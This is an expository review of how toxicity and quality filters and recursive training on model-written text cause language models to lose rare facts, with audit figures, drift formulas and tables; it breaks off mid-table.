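Filters with the same purpose also make different mistakes. The FastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText did. A developer who used both would remove about 3,860 sentences, about 46% more than with FastText alone.

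### What people would have kept

In a June 2026 audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues examined whether people agree with such filters. They tested four filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content during use. They extracted sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences they analysed.

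Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged.

These figures are not error rates for the whole corpus, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed. People are probably more willing to keep a disputed sentence than one that every system rejects. Suppose they would keep 95% of disputed sentences and 40% of the rest. They would then keep 89.5% of a sample that was nine-tenths disputed, but 67.5% of a corpus that was half disputed.

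The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time. Since they usually chose to keep a sentence, much of this agreement could have arisen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. Stranisci and colleagues describe the exercise as a first-pass audit, too small to capture how judgements of harm vary between cultures.

A decision to keep a sentence also doesn't mean the sentence is useful. The students kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, explaining that removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. But their most common reason for keeping text, given for 76 sentences, was that it contained practical information. One of these sentences described how doctors scrape off rough skin to examine the inside of a wart. A toxicity classifier used to filter Dolma, an open training corpus, had flagged it. The classifier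 clearly mistook this useful fact for harmful text, and cutting the text more finely would not have saved it.

The audit also reports that the systems flag mentions of some groups more often than others. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. The largest gap was in one guardrail, which flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central America and 26.2% of those that mentioned other regions. Many similar advertisements in the sample could explain a rate that high, and the published results do not rule this out.

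All these rates cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they do not show how often a system flags sentences about each group overall. Suppose at least one filter flagged 100 of every 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 200 of every 1,000 about cisgender people. At the rates above, the word list would have flagged 77 sentences in the first group and 97 in the second, a lower overall rate for sentences about transgender people. The actual overall rate may well be higher for them, but the audit doesn't report the totals needed to calculate it.

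C4's word list agreed moderately with two of the three guardrails (kappa of about 0.5 for each). If a filter removes a page because of its wording, a guardrail is therefore more likely than usual to flag that wording later. Even if the model learns a fact on the removed page from another page, the guardrail might block the answer.

### How quality filters choose

Quality filters are meant to remove spam, broken pages and text with little content. They usually remove much more text than harm filters do, so their mistakes can affect more facts.

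In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing the site's owner. They used software to extract the owners' occupations, interests and locations, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site to see whose pages the filters removed.

Four of the filters were classifiers trained to prefer text resembling a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to. When each classifier removed the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, it removed between 20% and 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites. One also removed about a quarter of pages from quilters' sites. Pages like these may contain practical details about old wiring or fabric that few other people write down.

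The bias was partly against the subject matter. Among occupations that a filter scored poorly, pages that used more of the occupation's vocabulary scored no better, and sometimes worse. A home inspector would therefore not improve a page's chances of passing the filter by writing more about inspecting homes.

The filters favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. They found a small link between a job's prestige and its quality scores, but no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores.

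One English-language detector removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many local names. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* lists minority dialects and languages with little online text among the material that filtering pipelines remove.

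*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* examines what a quality classifier selects. The classifier learns to tell a small reference set of good documents from ordinary web pages. If it does this perfectly, a document's score is

*g*/(*g* + *w*),

where *g* is how common that kind of document is in the reference set and *w* is how common it is on the web. Suppose one kind of document makes up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web. Its score is 0.67. Another kind makes up 0.1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web, so its score is 0.91. The filter prefers the second kind, even though it is twenty times rarer among the documents that the developer chose as good examples. Good text that resembles ordinary web pages is at a disadvantage.

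Researchers divided a reference set called KnowledgePile into tenths by classifier score, trained models on increasingly selective data and measured their loss on each tenth. As the filter became stricter, loss on the highest-scoring tenth fell steadily, but loss on the lowest-scoring tenth rose sharply. The average loss fell and then rose, which hid this difference. A strict filter can thus make a model worse at predicting some of the text that the developer used to define quality.

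*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* argues that removing the low-scoring tenths of the data is often beneficial, because they are probably noisier and resemble benchmark questions less. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But a document that doesn't resemble a school science question may still be the only source of a fact.

The researchers also tested whether the classifier scores measure general quality. They first damaged some data by shuffling the words in a proportion of documents. Models trained on cleaner data generally predicted the damaged data better than models trained on the damaged data did. Models trained on documents with higher classifier scores had no such general advantage in predicting documents with lower scores. The scores therefore seem to measure mainly similarity of style or subject, so a low score is weak evidence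 that a document contains nothing useful.

### Larger models and the unfiltered web

If filters remove useful text, a model with enough capacity and training might do better without them. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, using a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and five filtered versions of it. RefinedWeb, a set of rules for language, repetition and formatting, kept 13% of the tokens. DCLM-Baseline, which adds duplicate removal and a quality classifier, kept 2.1%. Mohri and colleagues trained models of several sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times, and compared the lowest loss achievable with each.

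Models with 15 million parameters stayed ahead when trained on four of the five filtered versions rather than the unfiltered text. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered text beat those trained on any of the filtered versions after enough training. The lowest loss overall, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on unfiltered text.

DCLM-Baseline might have done worse only because it left so little text, about 14 million tokens. So Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens filtered in the same way, and the unfiltered text still did better.

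Larger models could even learn from badly damaged text. When Mohri and colleagues added extra documents with their words in random order, models with 330 million parameters eventually did better than those trained without the extra documents. Only the model trained on eight times as much shuffled text as normal text had not caught up by the end of training. The researchers suggest that large models can keep junk from interfering with what they learn from good text, while small models lack the capacity.

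Unfiltered text needs a lot of computation to outperform filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token unfiltered sample to beat RefinedWeb, but about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion tokens. For all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. This prediction extrapolates to a collection 24,000 times larger than their biggest sample, so the real crossing point could be far from 10³⁰.

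### What average loss can miss

Mohri and colleagues measured average loss on three other collections of text. Two of them, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, are filtered, and language models wrote the third. These tests should have favoured filtering, but models trained on the unfiltered web still had lower loss, which makes the result stronger evidence about general ability. But many rare facts from the removed pages are probably missing from these tests too, so the scores do not show whether the models learned them.

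Even if a test included those facts, its average loss would barely change if the model lost one of them. If losing a fact raises the loss on one token from 1 to 10, and that token is one in a million in the test, the average rises by 0.000009. Losing a thousand such facts would raise it by 0.009, which a slight improvement in predicting common words could offset.

Things other than facts can also lower average loss. Shuffled documents improved the models' scores, probably because they still show which words tend to appear together. A shuffled report of a court case would connect the two parties but not preserve who sued whom.

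In a separate check more relevant to facts, Mohri and colleagues searched part of Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions and had a language model judge whether each supported or contradicted the correct answer. For medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 supporting documents and 0.23 contradicting ones. The other three subjects had even fewer contradictions relative to support. At least for these subjects, the unfiltered web is a better source of facts than it is reputed to be.

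They also give a simple model of when filtering improves an answer. Let *p* be the share of relevant training examples with the right answer, and suppose that the filter keeps a fraction *a* of the right examples and *b* of the wrong ones. After filtering, the probability that the model gives the right answer is

*pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Filtering helps only if it keeps a larger share of the right examples than of the wrong ones. In the medical genetics sample, about 92% of the examples are right. A filter that kept every right example and half of the wrong ones would raise that to 96%. A filter that judged only style might keep a tenth of each, which would leave the percentage unchanged but remove nine tenths of the examples.

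For rare facts, *a* can easily be zero. If three pages state a fact correctly, one gets it wrong, and the filter keeps only the wrong one, the model will learn the error. By this reasoning, filtering can either remove a rare fact or replace it with a mistake, though Mohri and colleagues did not test this case.

### When filtering is worth the cost

Developers still have good reasons to filter. *Towards Safer Pretraining* warns that training on unfiltered web text can reproduce toxic behaviour and spread misinformation. According to Stranisci and colleagues, experiments by Shayne Longpre and others found that toxicity filtering made models produce less unsafe text but lowered their benchmark scores.

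Quality filtering, by contrast, raises benchmark scores but doesn't reliably make text safer. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models of various sizes on 172 billion tokens selected from three web datasets. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random sample of the same size. But in Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, the Wikipedia-based quality classifier kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the toxic ones. Because lower toxicity and higher benchmark scores come largely from different filters, a developer who wants both has to use both kinds and accept the mistakes of each.

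Better harm filters can avoid some of those mistakes. *Towards Safer Pretraining* separates pages about a harmful topic from pages with toxic intent, which a word list cannot do. Running a classifier after the keyword list can also help. In *Deep Ignorance*, this second step kept about half of the final-stage training documents that the keyword list had flagged.

How many rare facts a quality filter loses depends on how much of the available text the developer could otherwise train on. If the developer can use only 2% of it, a random sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one of the three pages that contain a given fact. Most such facts would be missing with or without a filter, so choosing better pages loses few additional facts. A developer who could train on everything would have included all three pages, so the filter removed any that are missing.

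## Chance loss when models write the next corpus

A corpus can lose rare facts even if nobody filters it. When a model trained on one corpus writes the next, the new corpus is a random sample of what that model could write. Common facts appear in the sample many times, but a rare fact may not appear at all, which leaves the next model with no text to learn it from.

Population geneticists describe this kind of loss with the Wright–Fisher model. The population has a fixed size, and each member of a new generation copies its variant from a randomly chosen member of the previous one. No variant has an advantage, but a rare one disappears for good if no member of the new generation happens to copy it.

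### One round of copying

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Søren Riis applies this model to words. Suppose a simple program measures how often each word occurs in a corpus, then writes a new corpus of *M* tokens by drawing words at random with those frequencies. By Riis's Theorem 1, a word's expected frequency in the new corpus equals its frequency in the old one, so nothing systematically pushes rare words out. But a word with frequency *p* is absent from the new corpus with probability

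(1 − *p*)^*M*.

In a corpus of 100,000 tokens, a word that occurs once has a *p* of 0.00001 and a 37% chance of disappearing from the next corpus. It has a 37% chance of occurring exactly once and a 26% chance of occurring more than once, so its average count stays at one. A word that occurs five times has a 0.7% chance of disappearing.

A model that rewrites a corpus can lose more facts by chance than a filter does. In the invented corpus of 100,000 facts described earlier, a filter that removes 8.42% of documents at random loses about 4,300 facts. If a model instead rewrote that corpus at the same size, and on average stated each fact as often as before, it would lose about 21,000.

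If a model rewrites only a quarter of the corpus each round, drift is about 2.3 times slower than with full replacement, and a word with one copy has a 19% chance of disappearing in the first round. The share replaced doesn't affect a word's final odds, though. A word that starts with *k* of the *M* tokens eventually either disappears or takes over the whole corpus. Because its expected count never changes, its chance of taking over is *k*/*M* and its chance of disappearing is 1 − *k*/*M*.

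Riis also ran the process on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a trigram model, which chooses each word based on the two before it. After 12 rounds of full replacement, between 41% and 47% of the original words remained, but only 17% to 21% of the original three-word sequences. A sequence disappears if any of its words does, and it can also disappear while all three words survive elsewhere. A fact is more like a sequence than a word, because it depends on a particular combination. For example, a corpus could keep the names of two towns but lose the only statement that a railway once joined them.

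Drift removes rare mistakes in the same way. When Riis added unusual spellings to the Austen text, the spellings became rarer over the rounds, but so did Austen's own rare words.

### Many rounds of copying

A fact that survives one round is at risk again in the next. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how the risk builds up. If an item starts with *k* copies and its count varies from round to round like a count of rare random events, the chance that it has disappeared by round *t* is

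exp(−*k* *g*ₜ).

The factor *g* is 1 in the first round. Each later value is 1 − exp(−*g*), where *g* is the value from the previous round. The first five values are 1, 0.63, 0.47, 0.37 and 0.31. The table applies the formula to different starting counts.

| Copies at the start | Lost after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 91% |
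| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% | 76% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 4% | 18% | 40% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.01% |

The risk of losing a surviving item in any one round falls over time because items that survive the early rounds have usually gained copies by luck. Common items are safe for a very long time. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original corpus.

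Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, reached nearly the same result by treating frequency changes as continuous. With *N* samples per round and a starting frequency of *p*, they give the chance that an item has disappeared by round *t* as exp(−2*Np*/*t*). The product *Np* is the starting number of copies, so an item with 1,000 copies needs about 2,000 rounds to reach a 37% chance of loss, while an item with one copy faces that risk in the first round.

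Benati and colleagues mainly studied the round in which a distribution first loses an item. Earlier exact formulas required a calculation for every possible subset of items, which is impractical beyond a few dozen items. Their formula instead multiplies each item's separate chance of survival. In simulations with 100 items and a million samples per round, the first loss came after 45.6 rounds on average, against a prediction of 46.4. They then repeatedly retrained a small neural network on its own predictions of sequences built from 30 symbols. Over 100 repetitions, the times of first loss closely matched the formula and averaged 311 rounds.

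None of the 30 symbols was as rare as most facts are. In a corpus with thousands of facts that each appear only once, the same law implies that the first loss occurs in the first round.

### Drift in trained language models

In the best-known study of this process, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) defined model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation of models. In early collapse a model loses information about rare content, and in late collapse its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. They identified finite sampling as the main cause. Further errors arise when a model is not flexible enough or training fits it imperfectly.

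The main experiment used OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. The first model was trained further on Wikipedia articles, and each later model on text written by the one before it. Each later model predicted real text worse than the first. The decline was minor when each round kept a random 10% of the original data. The models wrote with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so the experiment combined chance loss with a preference for common wording.

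Le tested drift more directly by training trigram models on 30,000 tokens of Darwin or Herman Melville, then on one another's output for 12 rounds. Le used word frequencies alone, without fitting anything to the results, to predict how many rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) would survive. For text written entirely by the models, Le predicted that 20% of Darwin's rare words and 18% of Melville's would remain, and the experiment gave the same figures. The predictions were within three percentage points of the results for every mixture of fresh and model-written text tested.

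OPT-125m followed the drift prediction less closely. It lost slightly more rare words than predicted in the first round, but after ten rounds of training only on model-written text it still had 59% of the rare words, compared with the predicted 33%. Each round restarted from the same pretrained model, which had already learned many rare words from other text, so it could put some of the lost ones back.

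This reserve cannot help with facts that were missing from the pretrained model's training data. Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each to one of 50 cities. Some were mentioned hundreds of times per corpus and others about once. A model trained on entirely fresh text each round named the right city for 55% of them. When only 30% of the text was fresh and the previous model wrote the rest, the figure fell to 19%. Models that continued from their predecessor's weights, instead of restarting from the pretrained ones, reached 65% because they kept facts from earlier rounds and added new ones. On real scientific abstracts, though, continuing from the previous weights made models worse at predicting rare words than restarting did. The pretrained model already contained useful knowledge of the subject, and repeated training gradually erased it.

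Trained models also depart from drift because they do not reproduce their training data in exact proportion. When Gilestro ran several kinds of network through the same loop, two that generate sequences smoothed the distribution, giving some probability to items they had never seen. They lost variety more slowly than drift predicts, but they also kept producing items that did not exist in the original data. If the items were factual statements, part of the tail would consist of false ones. An image generator sharpened the distribution by favouring its most common outputs, and lost variety faster than drift predicts. Gilestro reproduced both patterns by adding one adjustable bias to the copying step.

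The rule a model uses to choose each word can also introduce bias. *GRAFT* (2026) reports that one GPT-2 model produced none of the rarest words under one rule and 1.27 times as many as human text contains under another, with nothing else changed. A developer who generates training text with a setting that strongly favors likely words may therefore remove much of the tail in one round, however large the generated corpus is.

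Losses in medical text are too large for drift to explain easily. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) started with 216,307 radiology reports and trained each new model only on its predecessor's reports. After four rounds, the vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports. In a corpus of constant size, drift would have left about 31% of the words after four rounds even if each had started with a single copy, so most of the loss must have come from the models' bias toward common phrases.

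A second experiment used a larger model and notes on glaucoma patients. The vocabulary more than tripled, but most of the new words were irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Someone who counted only distinct words might have concluded that the models' writing was becoming more varied.

### How fresh text maintains diversity

Fresh text can restore knowledge lost to drift, just as immigrants can bring a lost variant back into a population. Gilestro calculated how much fresh text this takes, using an exact model of inheritance that represents knowledge as a list of items, each with a probability. In each round, a new model receives *n* samples from its parent and *m* samples from the real distribution, which never changes. The new model's probabilities are the items' frequencies in the combined sample.

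Gilestro measures diversity as *H*, the probability that two randomly drawn items differ. It equals one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Without fresh text, the expected diversity after *t* rounds is

*H*₀(1 − 1/*n*)^*t*,

where *H*₀ is the starting value. Two samples in the new generation have a 1 in *n* chance of being copies of the same sample in the old one, so each round removes that fraction of the diversity. With 200 samples per round, half is gone after about 138 rounds.

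With fresh text, diversity stops falling at a level that depends on *m*. If *m* is small compared with *n*, that level is about

2*m*/(2*m* + 1)

of the real distribution's diversity. One fresh sample per round therefore keeps two thirds of it, and ten keep 95%.

The number of inherited samples does not appear in this formula, so ten fresh samples do as much for diversity in a training set of two million as in one of 200. If we trace two items from the current generation back through the rounds, the chance in any round that both come from the same earlier copy is about 1/*n*, and the chance that at least one came from fresh text is about 2*m*/*n*. The two items are identical if we reach a shared copy first, and as different as two independent draws from the real distribution if we reach fresh text first. A larger training set makes both events rarer by the same factor, so *n* does not affect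 which is likely to happen first. The probability of reaching fresh text first is 2*m*/(2*m* + 1).

Conservation biologists use a similar rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to stop a small population from becoming too inbred. Gilestro's simulations matched the exact version of the formula to within 0.5%. Trained networks needed more fresh data than the exact model. Without any, the image generator took fifteen rounds to go from drawing thirty kinds of handwritten digit to drawing only one. Keeping all thirty took about 10% real images per round, while about 5% kept 95% of the diversity in the exact model.

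### Why rare items remain at risk

Ten fresh samples per round keep 95% of the diversity but can't protect thousands of rare facts. This is because the diversity score, *H*, uses squared probabilities, which make it depend almost entirely on common items. For 1,000 items whose frequencies follow the same pattern as in the invented corpus, *H* is 0.97. If the 500 rarest items all disappear, half of the knowledge is lost, but *H* falls by less than 1%, to 0.96.

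Scores that count broad categories can also hide losses. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on a mixture of real pictures and its own output, with random changes to some of the generated pictures. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the final pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Odd-looking pictures near the edge of the category had kept the total up.

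For a single item, the question is whether it appears in the fresh text at all. An item with frequency *p* appears in a batch of *m* fresh samples with probability

1 − exp(−*mp*).

If an item makes up one in 10,000 real samples, ten fresh samples have a 0.1% chance of including it. With 10,000 fresh samples, the chance is 63%. Even then, the item may appear only once in a much larger training set, and the next round of copying may lose it again. The amount of fresh text a developer needs therefore depends on the rarest item they want to keep.

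Fresh text from earlier rounds helps somewhat, because models keep copying it. In Le's experiment with Darwin's text, a fresh tenth of the corpus contained only 15% as many rare words as the original corpus. After 12 rounds, each with a new fresh tenth, the whole corpus still had 49% as many. About two thirds of those rare words were therefore there only because a model had copied them from an earlier round.

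The survival of rare items also depends on which topics the fresh text covers. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of using the same number of fresh samples. About half of a topic's rare items survived when all the fresh samples came from that topic, compared with 7% when the samples came equally from all ten. Concentrating on one topic makes each of its items ten times as likely to be in the fresh batch, but the other nine topics get no fresh samples.

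### Larger and growing corpora

If finite samples cause drift, larger samples should reduce it. A word with a frequency of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 100,000 generated tokens, but only a 0.005% chance of being absent from a million. Losses would still build up over many rounds of a million tokens each, but more slowly.

*H* can be used to work out how fast the corpus would have to grow to stop this. If the sample size changes each round, the diversity left is the product of the factors (1 − 1/*n*), with each round's own *n*. This product still shrinks towards zero, though very slowly, when the corpus grows by a fixed amount each round, but it levels off above zero when the corpus doubles each round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves more generally that the sample must grow faster than linearly for models that make no systematic errors.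 Models with systematic errors need even faster growth. More output reduces sampling error but does not correct a model's preference for common phrases, which may help explain why He and colleagues found that generating more synthetic text did not prevent the decline in their medical models, while mixing in real reports did.

Another option is to keep the old text. Most experiments on collapse replace each corpus with the next, so the original data disappear after one round. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from letting data accumulate. They argue that collapse is not inevitable when data accumulate, even if the real share of the corpus shrinks towards zero. When Le's models trained on every previous corpus as well as the newest, no rare words disappeared from the training data, because it always included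 the original text.

The most optimistic result is for a corpus that keeps all its earlier text and also receives new real text each round. Wang, Niu and Li (2026) prove in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* that a model trained this way approaches the true distribution under fairly general conditions, though possibly very slowly. If real text makes up a tenth of each round's additions, the upper bound on the error after *t* rounds shrinks in proportion to *t*^(−0.1), so halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

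The proof also requires the real text to be a fair sample. If every batch has the same bias, the model converges to the biased distribution. A developer who passes all incoming text through one filter creates this bias, so the model would approach the filtered web, without the facts that the filter consistently removes.

### Filtering before copying

Filtering makes drift worse because it leaves fewer copies of a fact for the first model to learn from. Suppose a filter runs once on a human-written corpus and removes each carrier document with probability *q*. Models then rewrite what remains for *t* rounds without any preference. For each original carrier, either the filter removes it or all the copies descended from it die out by round *t*, which happens with probability exp(−*g*ₜ). A fact with *n* carriers therefore disappears with probability

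(*q* + (1 − *q*) exp(−*g*ₜ))^*n*.

The table uses the same values of *q* as the earlier example, in which the filter removed 30% of documents overall but 90% of those close to the hazard.

| Fact | Filter alone | Five rounds of copying alone | Filter, then five rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 carriers, *q* = 0.3 | 2.7% | 39% | 54% |
| 20 carriers, *q* = 0.3 | almost 0 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 3 carriers, *q* = 0.9 | 73% | 39% | 92% |
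| 20 carriers, *q* = 0.9 | 12% | 0.2% | 58% |

Filtering and copying interact most strongly in the last row. A fact with 20 carriers would almost certainly survive five rounds of copying alone, and it has an 88% chance of surviving the filter. But the filter leaves it with only two carriers on average, which puts it at high risk of being lost to drift. Together, the two processes remove it more than half the time. An audit straight after filtering would count most such facts as safe.

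Generating more text to replace the removed documents helps only a little. If the models restored the corpus to its original size, the chance of losing the fact in the last row would fall from 58% to 48%. The extra text would mostly repeat facts that the filter had not affected.

Discarding text does not always add to drift. In one of Le's comparisons, the trigram models generated twice as much text as they needed, and a filter discarded a random half. Rare words survived exactly as well as with no filter, because a random half of 60,000 generated tokens is equivalent to an ordinary sample of 30,000. The model could replace the discarded text because it still held everything it had learned. No model can do this when a filter removes the last human-written carrier before any model has trained on it. Le's filter also discarded text at random, whereas most real filters keep some kinds of text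 more often than others. Riis treats this selectivity as a separate force that acts alongside drift.

A filter can also reduce the supply of fresh copies. If each round adds 10,000 fresh samples, a fact that appears in an average of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of arriving in any given round. If the filter removes 90% of the documents that state it, the chance falls to about 10%. Such a fact would start with fewer copies, disappear sooner and return less often.

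## Biased filtering inside a training loop

Developers can also filter the text that models write for the next corpus. Because models write new text each round, the same filter can remove a further share of the text on a subject every time. Running an unchanged filter again on a fixed archive would remove nothing more.

Suppose that 90% of text about a rare disease passes a filter each round, while 95% of all other text passes. A model trained on the text that passed then generates a new corpus of the original size, covering each subject in the proportions it learned. Each round multiplies the ratio of disease text to other text by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. After ten rounds the ratio has fallen to 58% of its starting value, and it halves about every 13 rounds. Someone auditing any single round would see a gap of only five percentage points between the two pass rates.

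In genetic terms, this is direct selection against the disease text, with an *s* of about 0.05. A stronger bias removes text much faster. If models kept reproducing dialects faithfully, five rounds of filtering with C4's word list alone would reduce the ratio of African American English to White-aligned English as much as five independent filters with the same bias.

These calculations assume that pass rates stay the same. They could rise, because a model trained on text that passed the filter may write less of what triggered it. The loss would then slow, but only after the model had largely stopped producing the affected content.

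### Bias compared with drift

Drift leaves a fact's expected number of copies unchanged, but a biased filter lowers it every round. The table compares the chance of losing a fact through drift alone with the chance of losing it when its expected number of copies also falls by 5.3% a round, as in the disease example.

| Copies at the start | Rounds | Lost by drift alone | Lost by drift and bias |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
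| 3 | 10 | 60% | 69% |
| 100 | 100 | 14% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 200 | almost 0 | 98% |

A small bias adds little to the risk for a fact with three copies, which chance would probably remove anyway, but it matters more for common facts. Doubling a fact's copies roughly doubles how long it survives drift, but adds only about 13 rounds under a steady bias. Few developers would run a hundred rounds, so a bias this small mainly threatens facts that drift or an earlier filter has already made rare.

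Fresh text limits the loss but doesn't fully reverse it. If a tenth of the text entering each round is fresh and passes through the same filter, the disease text stops declining at about 64% of its original share.

No published experiment appears to use a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* inside such a loop. The closest studies select text or images for quality, correctness or resemblance to real data, and one includes a safety score.

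### Filtering against a partial reference

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied filters that keep generated samples if they resemble a set of real ones. They considered organisations such as hospitals and banks, which cannot pool their records and so can check generated data only against their own. A hospital that treats mostly adults, for example, would have few records of childhood diseases. A filter that measures only resemblance would therefore reject a generated record of a childhood disease, whether or not it was accurate.

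In Qiao and colleagues' mathematical version, the data follow a bell-shaped distribution. Each round keeps a fixed fraction of the generated samples, those closest to a target point. They prove that the average moves to the target and the variance, their measure of diversity, shrinks to zero, even if every round's data are added to all the earlier data, including the original real samples. Without selection, keeping the old data prevents this collapse.

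When data accumulate across rounds, the variance shrinks at least as fast as *t*^(−ψ), where *t* is the number of rounds and ψ depends on how much narrower the selected samples are than the existing data. By round *t*, the new samples make up only about 1/*t* of the data, so they reduce the overall variance by a fraction of about ψ/*t*. Compounding these reductions gives the power law. If ψ is 0.5, halving the variance takes four times as many rounds. If each round's data instead replace the previous round's, the variance falls by a roughly constant factor each round, which is much faster.

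The proof assumes that the data start close enough to the target for selection to pull them towards it. Variance would vanish even if the reference were not partial and the target were the centre of the true distribution, because keeping only the samples closest to the target always narrows the data. A partial reference determines which part of the distribution survives.

Qiao and colleagues also simulated 300 rounds with ten-dimensional data, both with and without selecting the best-scoring 5% of samples. Raising the number of samples per round from 100 to 500 slowed the loss of variance considerably without selection, but with selection the variance fell almost identically at every sample size. Generating more text therefore does not reduce the effect of a biased filter.

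They then tested image generators on three collections: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of vehicles and animals, including airplanes; STL-10, which has more varied pictures of objects; and CelebA, which has only faces. In each round, the generator produced 200,000 candidate images and the filter kept 50,000. When the reference contained only airplanes and the filter kept the images closest to the reference's average, the share of images from the other nine classes fell rapidly.

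In the main comparison, ten parties held skewed shares of the real images. The table shows results after ten rounds. FID measures how far the generated images are from real ones overall, so lower is better. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of what the model generates, so higher is better.

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 recall | STL-10 FID | STL-10 recall | CelebA FID | CelebA recall |
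|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 | 95 | 0.53 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the local average | 116 | 0.35 | 111 | 0.58 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Matched to local variation | 115 | 0.47 | 131 | 0.55 | 92 | 0.51 |
| Shared average reference | 85 | 0.57 | 69 | 0.63 | 75 | 0.62 |
| Scores from every party | 71 | 0.58 | 65 | 0.71 | 69 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, both filters with a local reference did worse than random selection on FID and recall. On STL-10 they had worse FID but slightly better recall, and on CelebA they did better on both. Qiao and colleagues attribute the CelebA result to the similarity of faces, since even a skewed set of faces shows the basic features of the rest. A partial reference is therefore most harmful when the missing material differs greatly from what the reference contains. Web text probably resembles CIFAR-10 more than CelebA in this respect because it covers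 so many subjects.

The methods in the last two rows are the proposed remedy. Both use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. They score each generated image by how much closer its removal would bring the generated set to the reference. In the better-performing method, every party contributes scores, and further images that suit the same party count for progressively less, so images that suit other parties can also be selected. The parties exchange intermediate distributions instead of raw records. The other method combines the parties' data into one average reference, which the developer can reuse each round. Both methods still depend on who takes part. If most parties have the same bias, the shared reference will have it too.

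These filters work like quality classifiers that prefer text resembling Wikipedia. A harm filter usually does the opposite, removing whatever resembles a hazard and keeping the rest. It could steadily reduce coverage of subjects close to the hazard, but the proof gives no reason to expect all other text to converge on a single point.

### A filter with known error rates

A filter inside the loop may also be there to prevent collapse. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analysed a classifier that tries to remove model-generated text and keep human text. If a share *a* of the incoming documents is real, and the classifier wrongly rejects a fraction *e*₁ of real documents and wrongly accepts a fraction *e*₂ of generated ones, the real share after filtering is

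*a*(1 − *e*₁)/(*a*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *a*)*e*₂).

This is higher than *a* whenever *e*₁ + *e*₂ < 1, which is when the classifier does better than guessing. The denominator is the fraction of documents the filter keeps. With *a* = 0.2, *e*₁ = 0.1 and *e*₂ = 0.3, filtering raises the real share from 20% to 43% but keeps only 42% of the documents.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also give a formula for how the model's error changes from round to round. In a simple model that estimates how often each word follows a given context, the expected squared error *R* after a round with *n* documents is approximately

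*V*/*n* + (1 − *b*)²*R*′,

where *R*′ is the previous model's error, *b* is the real share of the training data and *V* is a constant that depends on the true distribution. The first term is sampling error, which grows when filtering leaves fewer documents. The second is the error that generated text passes on, which shrinks when more of the data are real.

In the same example, the long-run results depend on whether the developer replaces the discarded text. The table shows the error divided by the error of a model trained once on a full-sized sample of real text.

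| Use of the classifier | Real share | Long-run error |
|---|---:|---:|
| No filter | 20% | 2.8 |
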